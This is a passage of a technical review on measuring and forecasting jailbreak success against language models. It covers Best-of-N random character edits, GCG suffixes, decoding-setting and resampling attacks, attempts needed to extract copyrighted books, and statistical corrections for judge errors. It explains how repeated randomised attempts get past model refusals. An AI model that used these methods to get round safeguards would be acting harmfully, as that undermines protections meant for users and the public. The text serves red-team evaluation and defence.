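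Hughes and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the variance that the edits add, not to any particular edit. When they used language models to compare lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts, the comparison revealed no difference. Most of the other evidence comes from tests on spoken requests. Of 480 random combinations of audio edits, none worked on more than 4% of requests, and a statistical model given the settings of each edit predicted success only slightly better than chance.

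Variance alone, however, doesn't help an attacker who draws a new edit for every attempt. Each attempt on a given request then has the same chance of success, which is the average over all possible edits. The chance of at least one success in N attempts depends only on this average, however much the individual edits differ. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reaches the same conclusion using a mathematical model of the attack. Variance helps only if it raises the average, which it does when the model almost always refuses the original request. The chance of success is then close to zero, so edits can raise it much more than they can lower it.

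Suppose an unedited request succeeds 0.01% of the time. Sending it 500 times gives a 5% chance of at least one success. Now suppose that one edit in 50 produces a prompt that works 30% of the time, and the others never work. The average success rate is then 0.6%, and 500 random edits give a 95% chance of at least one success.

### Sending a successful prompt again

In this example, an attacker who finds a working prompt and sends it again will fail 70% of the time. Hughes and colleagues found much the same in practice when they sent each successful prompt another 100 times. They report the success rate differently in different places:

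| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About 20% | An overall figure in the introduction |
| 30%, 25% and 15% | Averages for text, images and speech at temperature 1 |
| 32% and 47% | Text at temperatures 1 and 0, according to a table's caption |
| 29% and 33% | The same two averages, calculated from the entries in that table |

The last row is the safest to rely on for text because it can be checked against the results for each model, which at temperature 1 ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averages can also hide how unreliable a typical finding is. For speech, the average was 15% but the median was only about 2%.

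At temperature 0, most of the successful prompts worked either nearly every time or almost never. The average success rate was 33%, so about two thirds of these prompts must have depended on chance in sampling, because the model's most probable response to them was harmless.

A repeat rate of 30% is low for someone trying to reproduce a finding, but much higher than the success rate of a new random edit. If p is the chance that a particular edited prompt works, then for a single request:

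expected repeat rate = average of p² ÷ average of p

If every edit had the same probability p of success, a prompt that had already succeeded would work no more often than a new one. The more p varies between edits, the larger the gap between those two rates. Some of the 30% also comes from easy requests, for which many edits would succeed.

Biroli measured the gap more directly by sampling 300 responses to each of 100 edits per request, on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For a typical request to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted values imply that a new edit works about 1.3% of the time, while an edit that has already worked once works again about 6% of the time. Most of these experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires white-box access, but a check with character edits showed the same structure.

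Small further changes can also make a successful attack fail. In the speech experiments, Hughes and colleagues regenerated successful audio files with the same settings. The new files sounded identical, but the success rate dropped from 14.6% to 9.7%. Speeding up the original recording by 10% before applying the edits cut the rate to about a tenth.

### Stable rates and unstable findings

Success rates over many edits are much more repeatable. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran Best-of-N on GPT-4o with 100 attempts at each of 200 HarmBench requests. They used a different judge and got 54.5%, close to the original 49%. With sets this small, chance could explain the difference. The agreement also suggests that the simulated runs did not greatly inflate the original figure, unless the judge in *Fair ASR* was more lenient and hid the inflation.

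The same requests also tend to be difficult each time. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts needed to break them and repeated the experiment on GPT-4o-mini with different random seeds. The rankings had correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. Correlations between different models were typically 0.6 to 0.8. But the number of attempts needed for any one request often varied by orders of magnitude.

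A tester therefore can't check a fix by resending each previously successful prompt once. If a prompt works 30% of the time, a single retry will fail 70% of the time even if nothing has changed. Ten failed retries are better evidence, since the unchanged model would produce them only 3% of the time. For a prompt that works 2% of the time, reaching 95% confidence takes 149 failed retries. It makes more sense to run the whole search again with new edits and compare the success rates before and after the fix.

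### Stochastic Monkeys

Vega and colleagues had tested random edits on 17 models, with only 25 attempts per request, a month before Hughes and colleagues published. They used greedy decoding, so almost all the variation came from the edits. Their 450 requests came from SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 categories of harmful request.

They compared six operators. Three replaced, inserted or deleted characters throughout the prompt, and three added one random string at the start, at the end or somewhere in between. Each operator changed or added a number of characters equal to 5% of the prompt's length. The judge was a fine-tuned language model. To reduce its errors, they compared its verdicts with human ratings of 1,220 responses and set a separate success threshold for each operator.

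Random edits raised the success rate by up to 11 to 21 percentage points on the safety-trained models Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2. Edits throughout the prompt worked better than added strings, sometimes by a factor of two or more. Vega and colleagues suggest this is because edits throughout the prompt do more to split the request into token sequences unlike those in the safety training.

One model in the study, a version of Zephyr 7B, had been trained against GCG suffixes 20 tokens long. It also resisted random strings of about that length or longer, but was less resistant to shorter ones. It refused harmless questions more often when they ended in a long random string, so some of its resistance was probably a reaction to gibberish rather than to harmful intent.

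Vega and colleagues also ran their test with sampling, at temperatures of 0.7 and 1, using 25 unedited attempts as the baseline. Edits then tended to lower the success rate, although deleting characters still raised it on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, found large gains from edits at temperature 1.

The way each study counts successes may explain part of this. Best-of-N needs only one success, while Vega and colleagues' thresholds can exclude rare successes. How often the model complies with unedited requests also matters. Edits can raise the average chance of success when a model nearly always refuses, but if it already complies fairly often, they may just make the request harder to understand. Several of the models in the Stochastic Monkeys study had no explicit safety training and often complied with unedited requests.

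### Tests on newer models

In their 2025 conference paper, Hughes and colleagues add that Best-of-N works on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. John Hughes had earlier reported a result for the smaller o1-mini in an online comment. *Depth, Not Breadth* repeats the original character edits on three small open models.

| Study | Target model | Attempts per request | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
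| Hughes | o1-mini | 3,000 | 69% |
| *Depth, Not Breadth* | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 89% |
| *Depth, Not Breadth* | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 92% |
| *Depth, Not Breadth* | Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 62% |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 96% |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 93% |
| He and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 92% |
| He and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 71% |

All of these models are more than a year old, so the results don't show how well the method works on the strongest models of late 2026. In the two families that He and colleagues tested at different sizes, the larger model was more robust, but for Llama the difference was only three points. They judged responses with Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier. *Depth, Not Breadth* avoids this kind of judge because the classifier can flag a response that only repeats the harmful request. Models often repeat the request when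 they try to decode scrambled text, so the rates from He and colleagues may be somewhat too high.

Single attempts in *Depth, Not Breadth* succeeded much less often, at 11% on Llama, 17% on Qwen and 4% on Gemma. The chance of success must vary widely between requests to Gemma, since 38% of them failed on all hundred attempts.

The paper also proposes counting the distinct responses to each request to check that the attempts really differ. The researchers found they needed this check in their own work on another attack, where the prompt was fixed and the target ran at temperature 0, so their hundred attempts were effectively the same attempt.

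Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, used Best-of-N on commercial systems in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a copyrighted book and told it to continue the text exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers randomly edited the instruction but left the words from the book unchanged. An attempt succeeded if the response reproduced at least 60% of the true continuation in one unbroken run of words. This criterion is much less open to dispute than a judgement of harmfulness.

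For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied after 258 attempts and GPT-4.1 after 5,179. These are single runs with different settings, and the number of attempts needed varies greatly by chance, so the results don't establish that GPT-4.1 was twenty times as robust. But stopping the GPT-4.1 run at 1,000 attempts would have missed the failure.

Making this many attempts is harder outside a laboratory. He and colleagues point out that providers limit the rate of requests and may suspend accounts that repeatedly send harmful ones. Defences can also target the edits. *Depth, Not Breadth* tests SAGE, which instructs the model to assess a request before answering it. With SAGE in place, 100 character edits per request succeeded on 3% of requests to Llama and on none to Qwen or Gemma. The test used only character edits, so the low rates are not evidence that SAGE would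 stop an attacker who rewrote the request.

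## Predicting success at large budgets from a small number of trials

Hughes and colleagues spent $3,428 testing Gemini 1.5 Pro with 10,000 random edits of each request, and would have spent $343 with 1,000. A developer who could predict the result of the larger test from the smaller one would save the difference, and could also estimate what an attacker with a still larger budget would achieve. Researchers have proposed several formulas for this. The simple ones work well for predicting results at about ten times as many attempts as were tested, but researchers disagree about what happens beyond that.

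### The Best-of-N power law

Hughes and colleagues noticed that the success rate of their character edits rose very regularly with the number of attempts, and fitted this curve to it:

−log(ASR@N) = a N^(−b)

The left side, −log(ASR), shrinks toward 0 as N grows, and it equals 0 when every request has succeeded. The constant a is its value at one attempt, and b controls how fast it shrinks. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies it by 10^(−b).

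For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ASR@100 was 41.2% and ASR@1,000 was 62.7%. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 0.887 and 0.467, so the tenfold increase in attempts multiplied −log(ASR) by 0.526. Multiplying by 0.526 again gives 0.246, which corresponds to a predicted ASR@10,000 of 78.2%, compared with a measured rate of 78.0%. The same calculation comes within 1.3 percentage points of the measured rate for all six models with published costs.

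The actual forecasts were less accurate. Hughes and colleagues used 1,000 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The average error was 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech). The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with high success rates.

The main problem is probably the number of attempts on record, not the shape of the curve. The rates at 100 and 1,000 attempts in the calculation above come from resampling the full 10,000-attempt runs, so they already reflect requests that broke late. If only 1,000 attempts were on record, resampling would treat every request that had not yet broken as unbreakable, and the curve would level off too early.

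To correct the forecasts, Hughes and colleagues gave each unbroken request a small, randomly chosen chance of success. This cut the error for text from 5.0 to 3.3 points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But for images, the corrected forecasts were 32 points too high on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 points too high on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The forecast depends heavily on how hard the unbroken requests are to break, and a short test provides little information about that.

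### Where the power law comes from

A power law is surprising because a single request with success chance p stays unbroken after N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this against the Best-of-N data and found that individual requests followed the exponential curve and only the average over requests followed a power law.

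Suppose a benchmark has four equal groups of requests, with success chances of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per attempt. Then ASR@10 is 19%, ASR@100 is 43%, ASR@1,000 is 68% and ASR@10,000 is 91%. Each group's success rate rises quickly once N is large enough, but the average rises slowly because each tenfold increase in N brings only about one more group to a high success rate.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a mixture of easy and hard requests gives a power law with exponent b if the share of requests with a success chance below p is proportional to p^b when p is small. With b = 0.3, for example, about half as many requests have a chance below 0.01% as below 0.1%, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. Under mild conditions, a true power law also implies this distribution of success chances.

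This explains an exception in the original experiments. The success rate on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request to this model broke within the budget, so there were no nearly unbreakable requests to slow the curve down. (The final rate of 94% is lower than 100% probably because the manual review rejected some of the successes.)

### SABER: forecasting from the spread of success chances

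Feng and colleagues estimate how success chances vary between requests and derive the curve from that. Their method, SABER, assumes that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1)

To find the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts, one averages (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only changes the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the average has an exact solution:

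1 − ASR@N = Γ(α+β) Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, the ratio Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N) is close to N^(−α). The other terms don't depend on N and can be written as a constant C:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C N^(−α)

The unbroken share therefore falls as a power of N. The exponent α is smaller when more requests have success chances close to zero.

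The version of SABER that performed best in most tests avoids calculating C. It divides the formula for the large budget N by the formula for the test budget n, and C cancels. Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose a test with 100 attempts per request gives an ASR of 40% and an estimated α of 0.3. For a forecast at 1,000 attempts, n/N is 0.1, and 0.1^0.3 is about 0.5. The unbroken share therefore halves from 60% to 30%, and the forecast ASR is 70%. At 10,000 attempts, the unbroken share halves again to 15%, and the forecast ASR is 85%.

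The Best-of-N formula with the same exponent would give only 63% at 1,000 attempts. The two formulas give nearly the same prediction when the success rate is close to 100%, because −log(ASR) is then almost equal to 1 − ASR, but they can differ by several percentage points at lower rates.

To estimate α, the tester needs the number of successes for each request, and so has to continue after the first success. A program then finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. With this method, a request with no successes in 100 attempts counts as hard but not impossible.

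Feng and colleagues tested the method with three attacks, two target models and two judges, using 100 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests to predict ASR@1,000. The average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 points, according to the abstract and results table, though the paper's introduction gives 1.25. The baseline, which assumes that each request's observed success rate is its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. Its forecasts are too low because it gives any request with no successes in 100 attempts a zero chance of succeeding.

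For random character edits, the results were:

| Target model | Judge | Measured ASR@1,000 | Baseline forecast | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | General language model | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench classifier | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General language model | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |

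The 6-point error in the second row is SABER's largest across the 12 combinations. The method needs a reasonable number of requests as well as attempts. Its average error was 1.7 points with 159 requests, 2.1 with 80, and 2.9 with 40.

Which of two attacks succeeds more often can also depend on the number of attempts. ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes, succeeded more often than random edits on a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini. Random edits overtook it by the fifteenth attempt, and at 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. A developer who chose between the two attacks by their one-attempt success rates would have picked the less effective one for simulating a persistent attacker.

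The formula can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. For random edits on Llama-3.1-8B, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict that a 95% rate would take 466 attempts, and the true number was 484. They state that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but under their formula it grows more slowly. If the success rate is 40% at 100 attempts, reaching 95% takes about 400,000 attempts when α is 0.3 and about 6,300 when α is 0.6.

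### Spending the test budget on hard requests

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) fits a similar Beta model and explains why fitting a straight line to early success rates is unreliable. The rates at different N come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some rates are more precise than others. Ordinary regression ignores both problems. A power law also usually appears only at large N, so a short test may measure a part of the curve that the power law doesn't describe.

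Kazdan and colleagues also divide the attempts unequally among requests. Whether a request succeeds 25% or 75% of the time makes no difference to a forecast for 1,000 attempts, because it will almost certainly succeed at least once in either case. Their program therefore gives each new attempt to the request that looks hardest so far. In simulations with many easy requests and one very hard one, this gave much better forecasts than dividing the attempts equally. On real data, they found it difficult to separate this benefit from that of the better statistical model.

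### The trap model

Biroli disputes that success rates follow a power law at all. The alternative is a model borrowed from the physics of glasses, in which a particle escapes from a trap by crossing an energy barrier. Here, escaping means producing a harmful response, and the chance that one response to an edited request is harmful is

p = e^(−A − h/T)

The probability of success on one trial is p = exp(−(A + h/T)), capped at 1. A is the request's barrier, h is an additional barrier that varies at random from edit to edit, and T is the sampling temperature. With A = 2, h = 3 and T = 1, p is 0.7%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers h/T from 3 to 2 and raises p to 1.8%.

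Five numbers describe a model's resistance to a given kind of edit: the average and spread of A across requests, the average and spread of a parameter that sets how large h tends to be for each request, and the correlation between that parameter and A.

The model separates two budgets that most studies combine: N, the number of edits, and M, the number of completions (responses) sampled for each edit. A request remains unbroken only if all N × M responses are safe. In the earlier example, where one edit in 50 produces a prompt that works 30% of the time and the others never work, an attacker with 100 attempts could divide them in several ways:

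| Edits (N) | Completions per edit (M) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 45% |
| 10 | 10 | 18% |
| 1 | 100 | 2% |

If the attacker's budget counts every attempt equally, using a new edit each time is always at least as good as reusing an old one. Biroli calculates that a handful of completions per edit can be more efficient when the budget is measured in computation. The model has to process each new prompt but can reuse that work for further completions.

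With one completion per edit, the trap model and SABER differ mainly in how they describe the hardest requests. In the trap model, the logarithm of a request's average success chance roughly follows a bell curve. This makes extremely hard requests rarer than under SABER's Beta distribution, so the unbroken share falls with an exponent that gradually increases with N instead of staying constant.

Biroli measured this drift on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using two automated judges, the safety classifier Granite Guardian and HarmBench's own:

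| Exponent at N edits | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, Granite Guardian | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Measured, HarmBench | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Trap model, HarmBench | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

If a forecast held the HarmBench exponent at 0.24 from 100 edits onwards, its unbroken share at 3,000 edits would be about twice what these measurements imply. This error matters a great deal if the true share is 30%, but much less if it is 1%.

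The main experiments used 400 AdvBench requests and two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each request received 100 edits with 300 completions each, and a separate run of 10,000 edits with one completion each tested the forecasts. With Granite Guardian as the judge, the trap model's forecasts of the share of requests still unbroken beyond 100 edits were typically off by a factor of 1.2. Forecasts from the Beta distribution that SABER uses were typically off by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger one. The trap model also did better than the Beta distribution with the HarmBench judge.

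This is good evidence that the exponent drifts, but the forecast required many responses. The fit used 30,000 per request to predict the result of 10,000 attempts, whereas Feng and colleagues used 100 to predict 1,000. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 edits.

The tests also cover only small open models. Biroli did not have the computing power to repeat them on frontier models and notes that the terms of service of proprietary models prohibit such tests. The only run with character edits tested 100 edits of each of 100 requests on the smaller Qwen model, and the trap model reproduced the success rates with an average error of 1.7 points. The runs with 10,000 edits all added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead, so no run directly tests the trap model's long-range forecasts on the edits a black-box attacker would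 use.

### A disputed exponential crossover

Some experiments show the unbroken share falling even faster at large N. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, sampled repeated responses to harmful requests, with and without adversarial text such as a GCG suffix. Without the added text, the results followed a power law. With it, the unbroken share on weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct followed a power law at first and then fell exponentially:

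1 − ASR@N ≈ C N^(−ν) e^(−μN)

The value of μ depends on the hardest requests. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If attempts on even the hardest request succeed 1% of the time, μ is about 0.01, and the exponential factor starts to dominate after a few hundred attempts. Halder and colleagues conclude that a strong attack on a weak model makes every request at least slightly vulnerable. On a stronger OpenAI model, the power law persisted even with the adversarial text.

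Biroli's simpler explanation is that a benchmark has a limited number of requests, so one of them must be the hardest. Once all the others have broken, the curve follows that one request and becomes exponential. The curve in the example with four groups becomes exponential because no requests are harder than the fourth group. Its unbroken share falls from 9% to about 0.001% between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts.

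To test this explanation, Biroli drew random subsets of different sizes from the 400 requests. Each subset's curve became exponential once its hardest request dominated, which happened later in larger subsets. The timing also depended on the judge. On the smaller Qwen model, the change came at roughly 100 edits with Granite Guardian but had not appeared by 10,000 edits with HarmBench's stricter classifier.

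These experiments used random noise, not GCG suffixes, so they don't rule out the mechanism that Halder and colleagues propose. A suffix that gave every possible request at least a 1% chance of success would produce a real crossover, and adding more requests would not keep moving that crossover to larger N. Repeating the suffix experiments on much larger sets of requests could distinguish between the two explanations. Until then, an exponential fall at the end of a benchmark's curve is weak evidence about requests outside the benchmark.

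### From a test set to deployment

Similarly, a developer may test a model on a thousand queries before release, but users will send billions, and some will be more dangerous than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts how dangerous the worst of these queries will be.

Jones and colleagues start from the elicitation probability of a query, the chance that a sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, so it roughly estimates the highest probability among n queries. They found that −log Q(n) falls approximately as a power of n. This resembles the Best-of-N formula, but here n counts different queries, and Q describes the worst query instead of the share of requests that succeed.

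Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The tenfold increase in n takes the base-10 logarithm of Q from −6 to −4, which multiplies it by two thirds. Applying the same factor for two more tenfold increases gives −2.67 and then −1.78, so the worst of 100,000 queries would be expected to succeed about 1.7% of the time.

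The method is supported by extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in big samples tend towards one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for the transformed probability −log(−log p). They fit a straight line to the ten highest values in the test, so one unusual query can change the forecast a lot.

For the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 queries predicted the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true probability, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large.

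Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling full responses and looking for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The risks from many queries can add up even if no single query is very dangerous, just as they do over repeated attempts at one request. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of a factor of about 20 when they used 1,000 test queries.

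The same forecasts can help a red team choose which model to get its queries from. Jones and colleagues compared spending a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model with spending it on fewer queries from a better one. The forecasts were right about which option was better 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts' accuracy rose to 79%.

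The study's forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test. Going from a thousand queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

### What the forecasts hold fixed

All these methods assume that the test requests are representative of the ones that matter later. In the trap-model experiments with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, only 5 of 400 AdvBench requests remained unbroken after 10,000 edits, but 86 of 200 HarmBench requests remained unbroken after 1,950. A forecast fitted to the AdvBench requests would therefore be far too high for the HarmBench requests. For this reason, Feng and colleagues describe their α and β as properties of one combination of requests, attack, target model and judge.

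The edits also have to come from the same distribution throughout. When Biroli doubled the noise strength on the smaller Qwen model, the per-attempt success rate for a typical request rose from 0.1% to 4.5%. Changing the strength halfway through a test would make the earlier counts useless for predicting the later ones.

False successes also accumulate with N. A judge with a small, constant false-positive rate would eventually record a success for every request, and the curve would show an exponential crossover caused entirely by the judge.

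The prediction also assumes that attempts on each request are independent and have a constant chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues note that this excludes attacks that learn from earlier responses, and Biroli excludes GCG for the same reason. The chance of success can also change if the provider updates the model or the attacker combines methods. Hughes and colleagues placed 100 examples of a model complying with harmful requests before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then applied random edits. The combined attack needed 218 attempts to match the success rate of random edits alone after 6,000.

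## Comparing attack methods fairly: a published result re-examined

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that a very simple attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. The attack leaves the request unchanged and varies only the decoding settings, such as the temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined this result in January 2026 and found that the two percentages measure different things.

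### One response against 392

Huang and colleagues used 49 decoding settings. Some changed the temperature, and others restricted each choice of token to the most probable candidates. For each request, they sampled eight responses per setting, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and a separate judge assessed it. For GCG, they ran 500 steps on each request and sampled one response to the finished suffix.

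| | Varied decoding settings | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Unchanged request | Request with optimised suffix |
| Responses sampled per request | 392 | 1 |
| Reported success rate | 89% | 31% |

The 89% is therefore close to an ASR@392, while the 31% is an ASR@1. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. If all requests were equally hard, a 0.56% chance per response would be enough to produce the reported 89%.

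Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison. GCG goes through 500 suffixes to reach its final one, so a tester could sample one response to each of 392 of them and count the attack as successful if any response succeeds.

They also repeated the decoding experiment with 49 responses from each setting instead of eight. On the 13B model, the average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% for almost every setting and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. This is lower than GCG's 31%, so GCG might overtake the decoding method if each got one response, although the figures come from separate experiments.

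The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses did rise with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance of success to others that had almost none. Suppose one request succeeds 40% of the time and another never does. The average is 20%, and with 49 responses each, only the first request will succeed at least once. If a higher temperature changes the chances to 38% and 2%, the average is still 20%, but the second request now has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 responses. Most of the attack's apparent strength came from repeated sampling, which doesn't require tailoring the settings to each request.

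### Resampling as a baseline

If repeated sampling is this effective, a new attack should have to beat it. Chouldechova and colleagues applied this test to a study by Chu and colleagues that compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Each method had about 50 attempts per request and needed only one to succeed, while the baseline, an unedited request, had a single attempt.

Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts as well. They sent the study's 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, unedited, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of requests. In the original study, the best of the 17 methods reached 88% on this model, with a margin of 4 points, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

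The two experiments used different judges, which Chouldechova and colleagues expect to agree on most responses. There is still some reason to doubt the 83%. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) also resampled unedited requests at different temperatures, on Llama 3.1 8B. Success peaked near a temperature of 1.0 and fell sharply above it because the responses became incoherent. Llama 2 may stay more coherent at high temperatures, or the judge may have counted some incoherent text as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues used the small classifier from the decoding study, and Huang and colleagues had already found it flagging responses that contained only end-of-text or unknown-token markers.

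The requests were also easy to get answered. Chu and colleagues had recorded a 31% success rate for unedited requests to this model, even with a single attempt. One of the supposedly harmful requests was "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?"

Beyer and colleagues' results give a better idea of how strong the baseline is on harder requests. They used 100 requests from HarmBench and four open models, two of which had extra defences. One was Llama 3 with circuit breakers, and the other was a version of Llama 2 trained to resume refusing even after it has begun to comply.

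| Target model | Unedited, 1 response | Unedited, 1,000 responses | GCG, 1 response | GCG, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 51% | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 71% | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 1% | 13% | 3% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B, extra refusal training | 1% | 9% | 6% | 37% |

On every model, sampling 1,000 responses to the unedited requests succeeded more often than sampling one response to GCG prompts. But on the Llama 2 model, sampling 50 responses to GCG prompts succeeded four times as often as sampling 1,000 to the unedited requests. Resampling is a strong baseline for ordinary models but a weak one for some defended models, so a study has to measure this baseline on the model it targets.

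The number of responses also affects which model looks safer. Against GCG, Gemma appears more robust than Llama 3.1 with one response, but less robust with 50.

### Comparable quantities and valid measurement

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. Conceptual coherence requires the two rates to estimate quantities worth comparing. Measurement validity requires each rate to measure its quantity accurately.

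They explain conceptual coherence with a clinical trial. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, the new drug could look better without being better, and recruiting more patients wouldn't fix the comparison. Comparing an ASR@392 with an ASR@1 has the same flaw. A confidence interval shows how precisely an experiment measured its quantity, not whether two experiments measured the same quantity.

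Poorly chosen requests can make a measured success rate misleading, just as a faulty judge can. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks on political requests succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI's policy prohibited political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in this category with the policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, would be borderline in seven, and would be clearly acceptable in two. Many of the requests asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, without giving it enough detail to do so. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that the model breaks the policy.

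Researchers can rarely fix either problem afterwards. Unless they saved every response, nobody can recalculate the success rate for a different number of attempts or rescore the responses with a better judge.

### How judge errors shift a success rate

Let α be the true success rate, the share of responses that really are successes. The judge's true positive rate, t, is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false positive rate, f, is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Real successes make up a share α of the responses, so flagged successes make up tα. Failures make up 1 − α, so wrongly flagged failures make up f(1 − α). The expected measured rate is the sum:

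measured ASR = tα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally safe, each with a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of responses from both systems, but it scores one at 46% and the other at 60%. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
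| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Real successes flagged, as a share of all responses | 38% | 45% |
| Failures flagged, as a share of all responses | 8% | 15% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge is equally accurate on both systems but makes different kinds of mistakes. It misses more successful attacks on A and counts more failed attacks on B as successes. If the true attack success rate on B were 45%, the measured rate would still be 57%, and B would look less safe than A despite being safer.

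Andriushchenko and colleagues found something similar when they tested one attack on two Claude models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, which reverses the order. They also noticed that both their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, an error that was rare on other models.

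A tester who knows t and f can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (measured ASR − f) / (t − f)

Epidemiologists have long used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives its statistical error for model judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides code for the estimator. The correction gives the true 50% for both systems, with (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 for system B and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 for system A.

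But the tester has to estimate t and f separately for each system, using responses that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of estimates for several models can bias a comparison or even reverse it. In the example, the true positive rate averages 83% and the false positive rate averages 23%. Correcting both systems with these averages gives 38% for A and 62% for B, which widens a false gap of 14 points to about 23.

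The correction also magnifies random error because it divides by t − f. The margin of error from sampling grows by two thirds when t − f is 0.6 and tenfold when it is 0.1.

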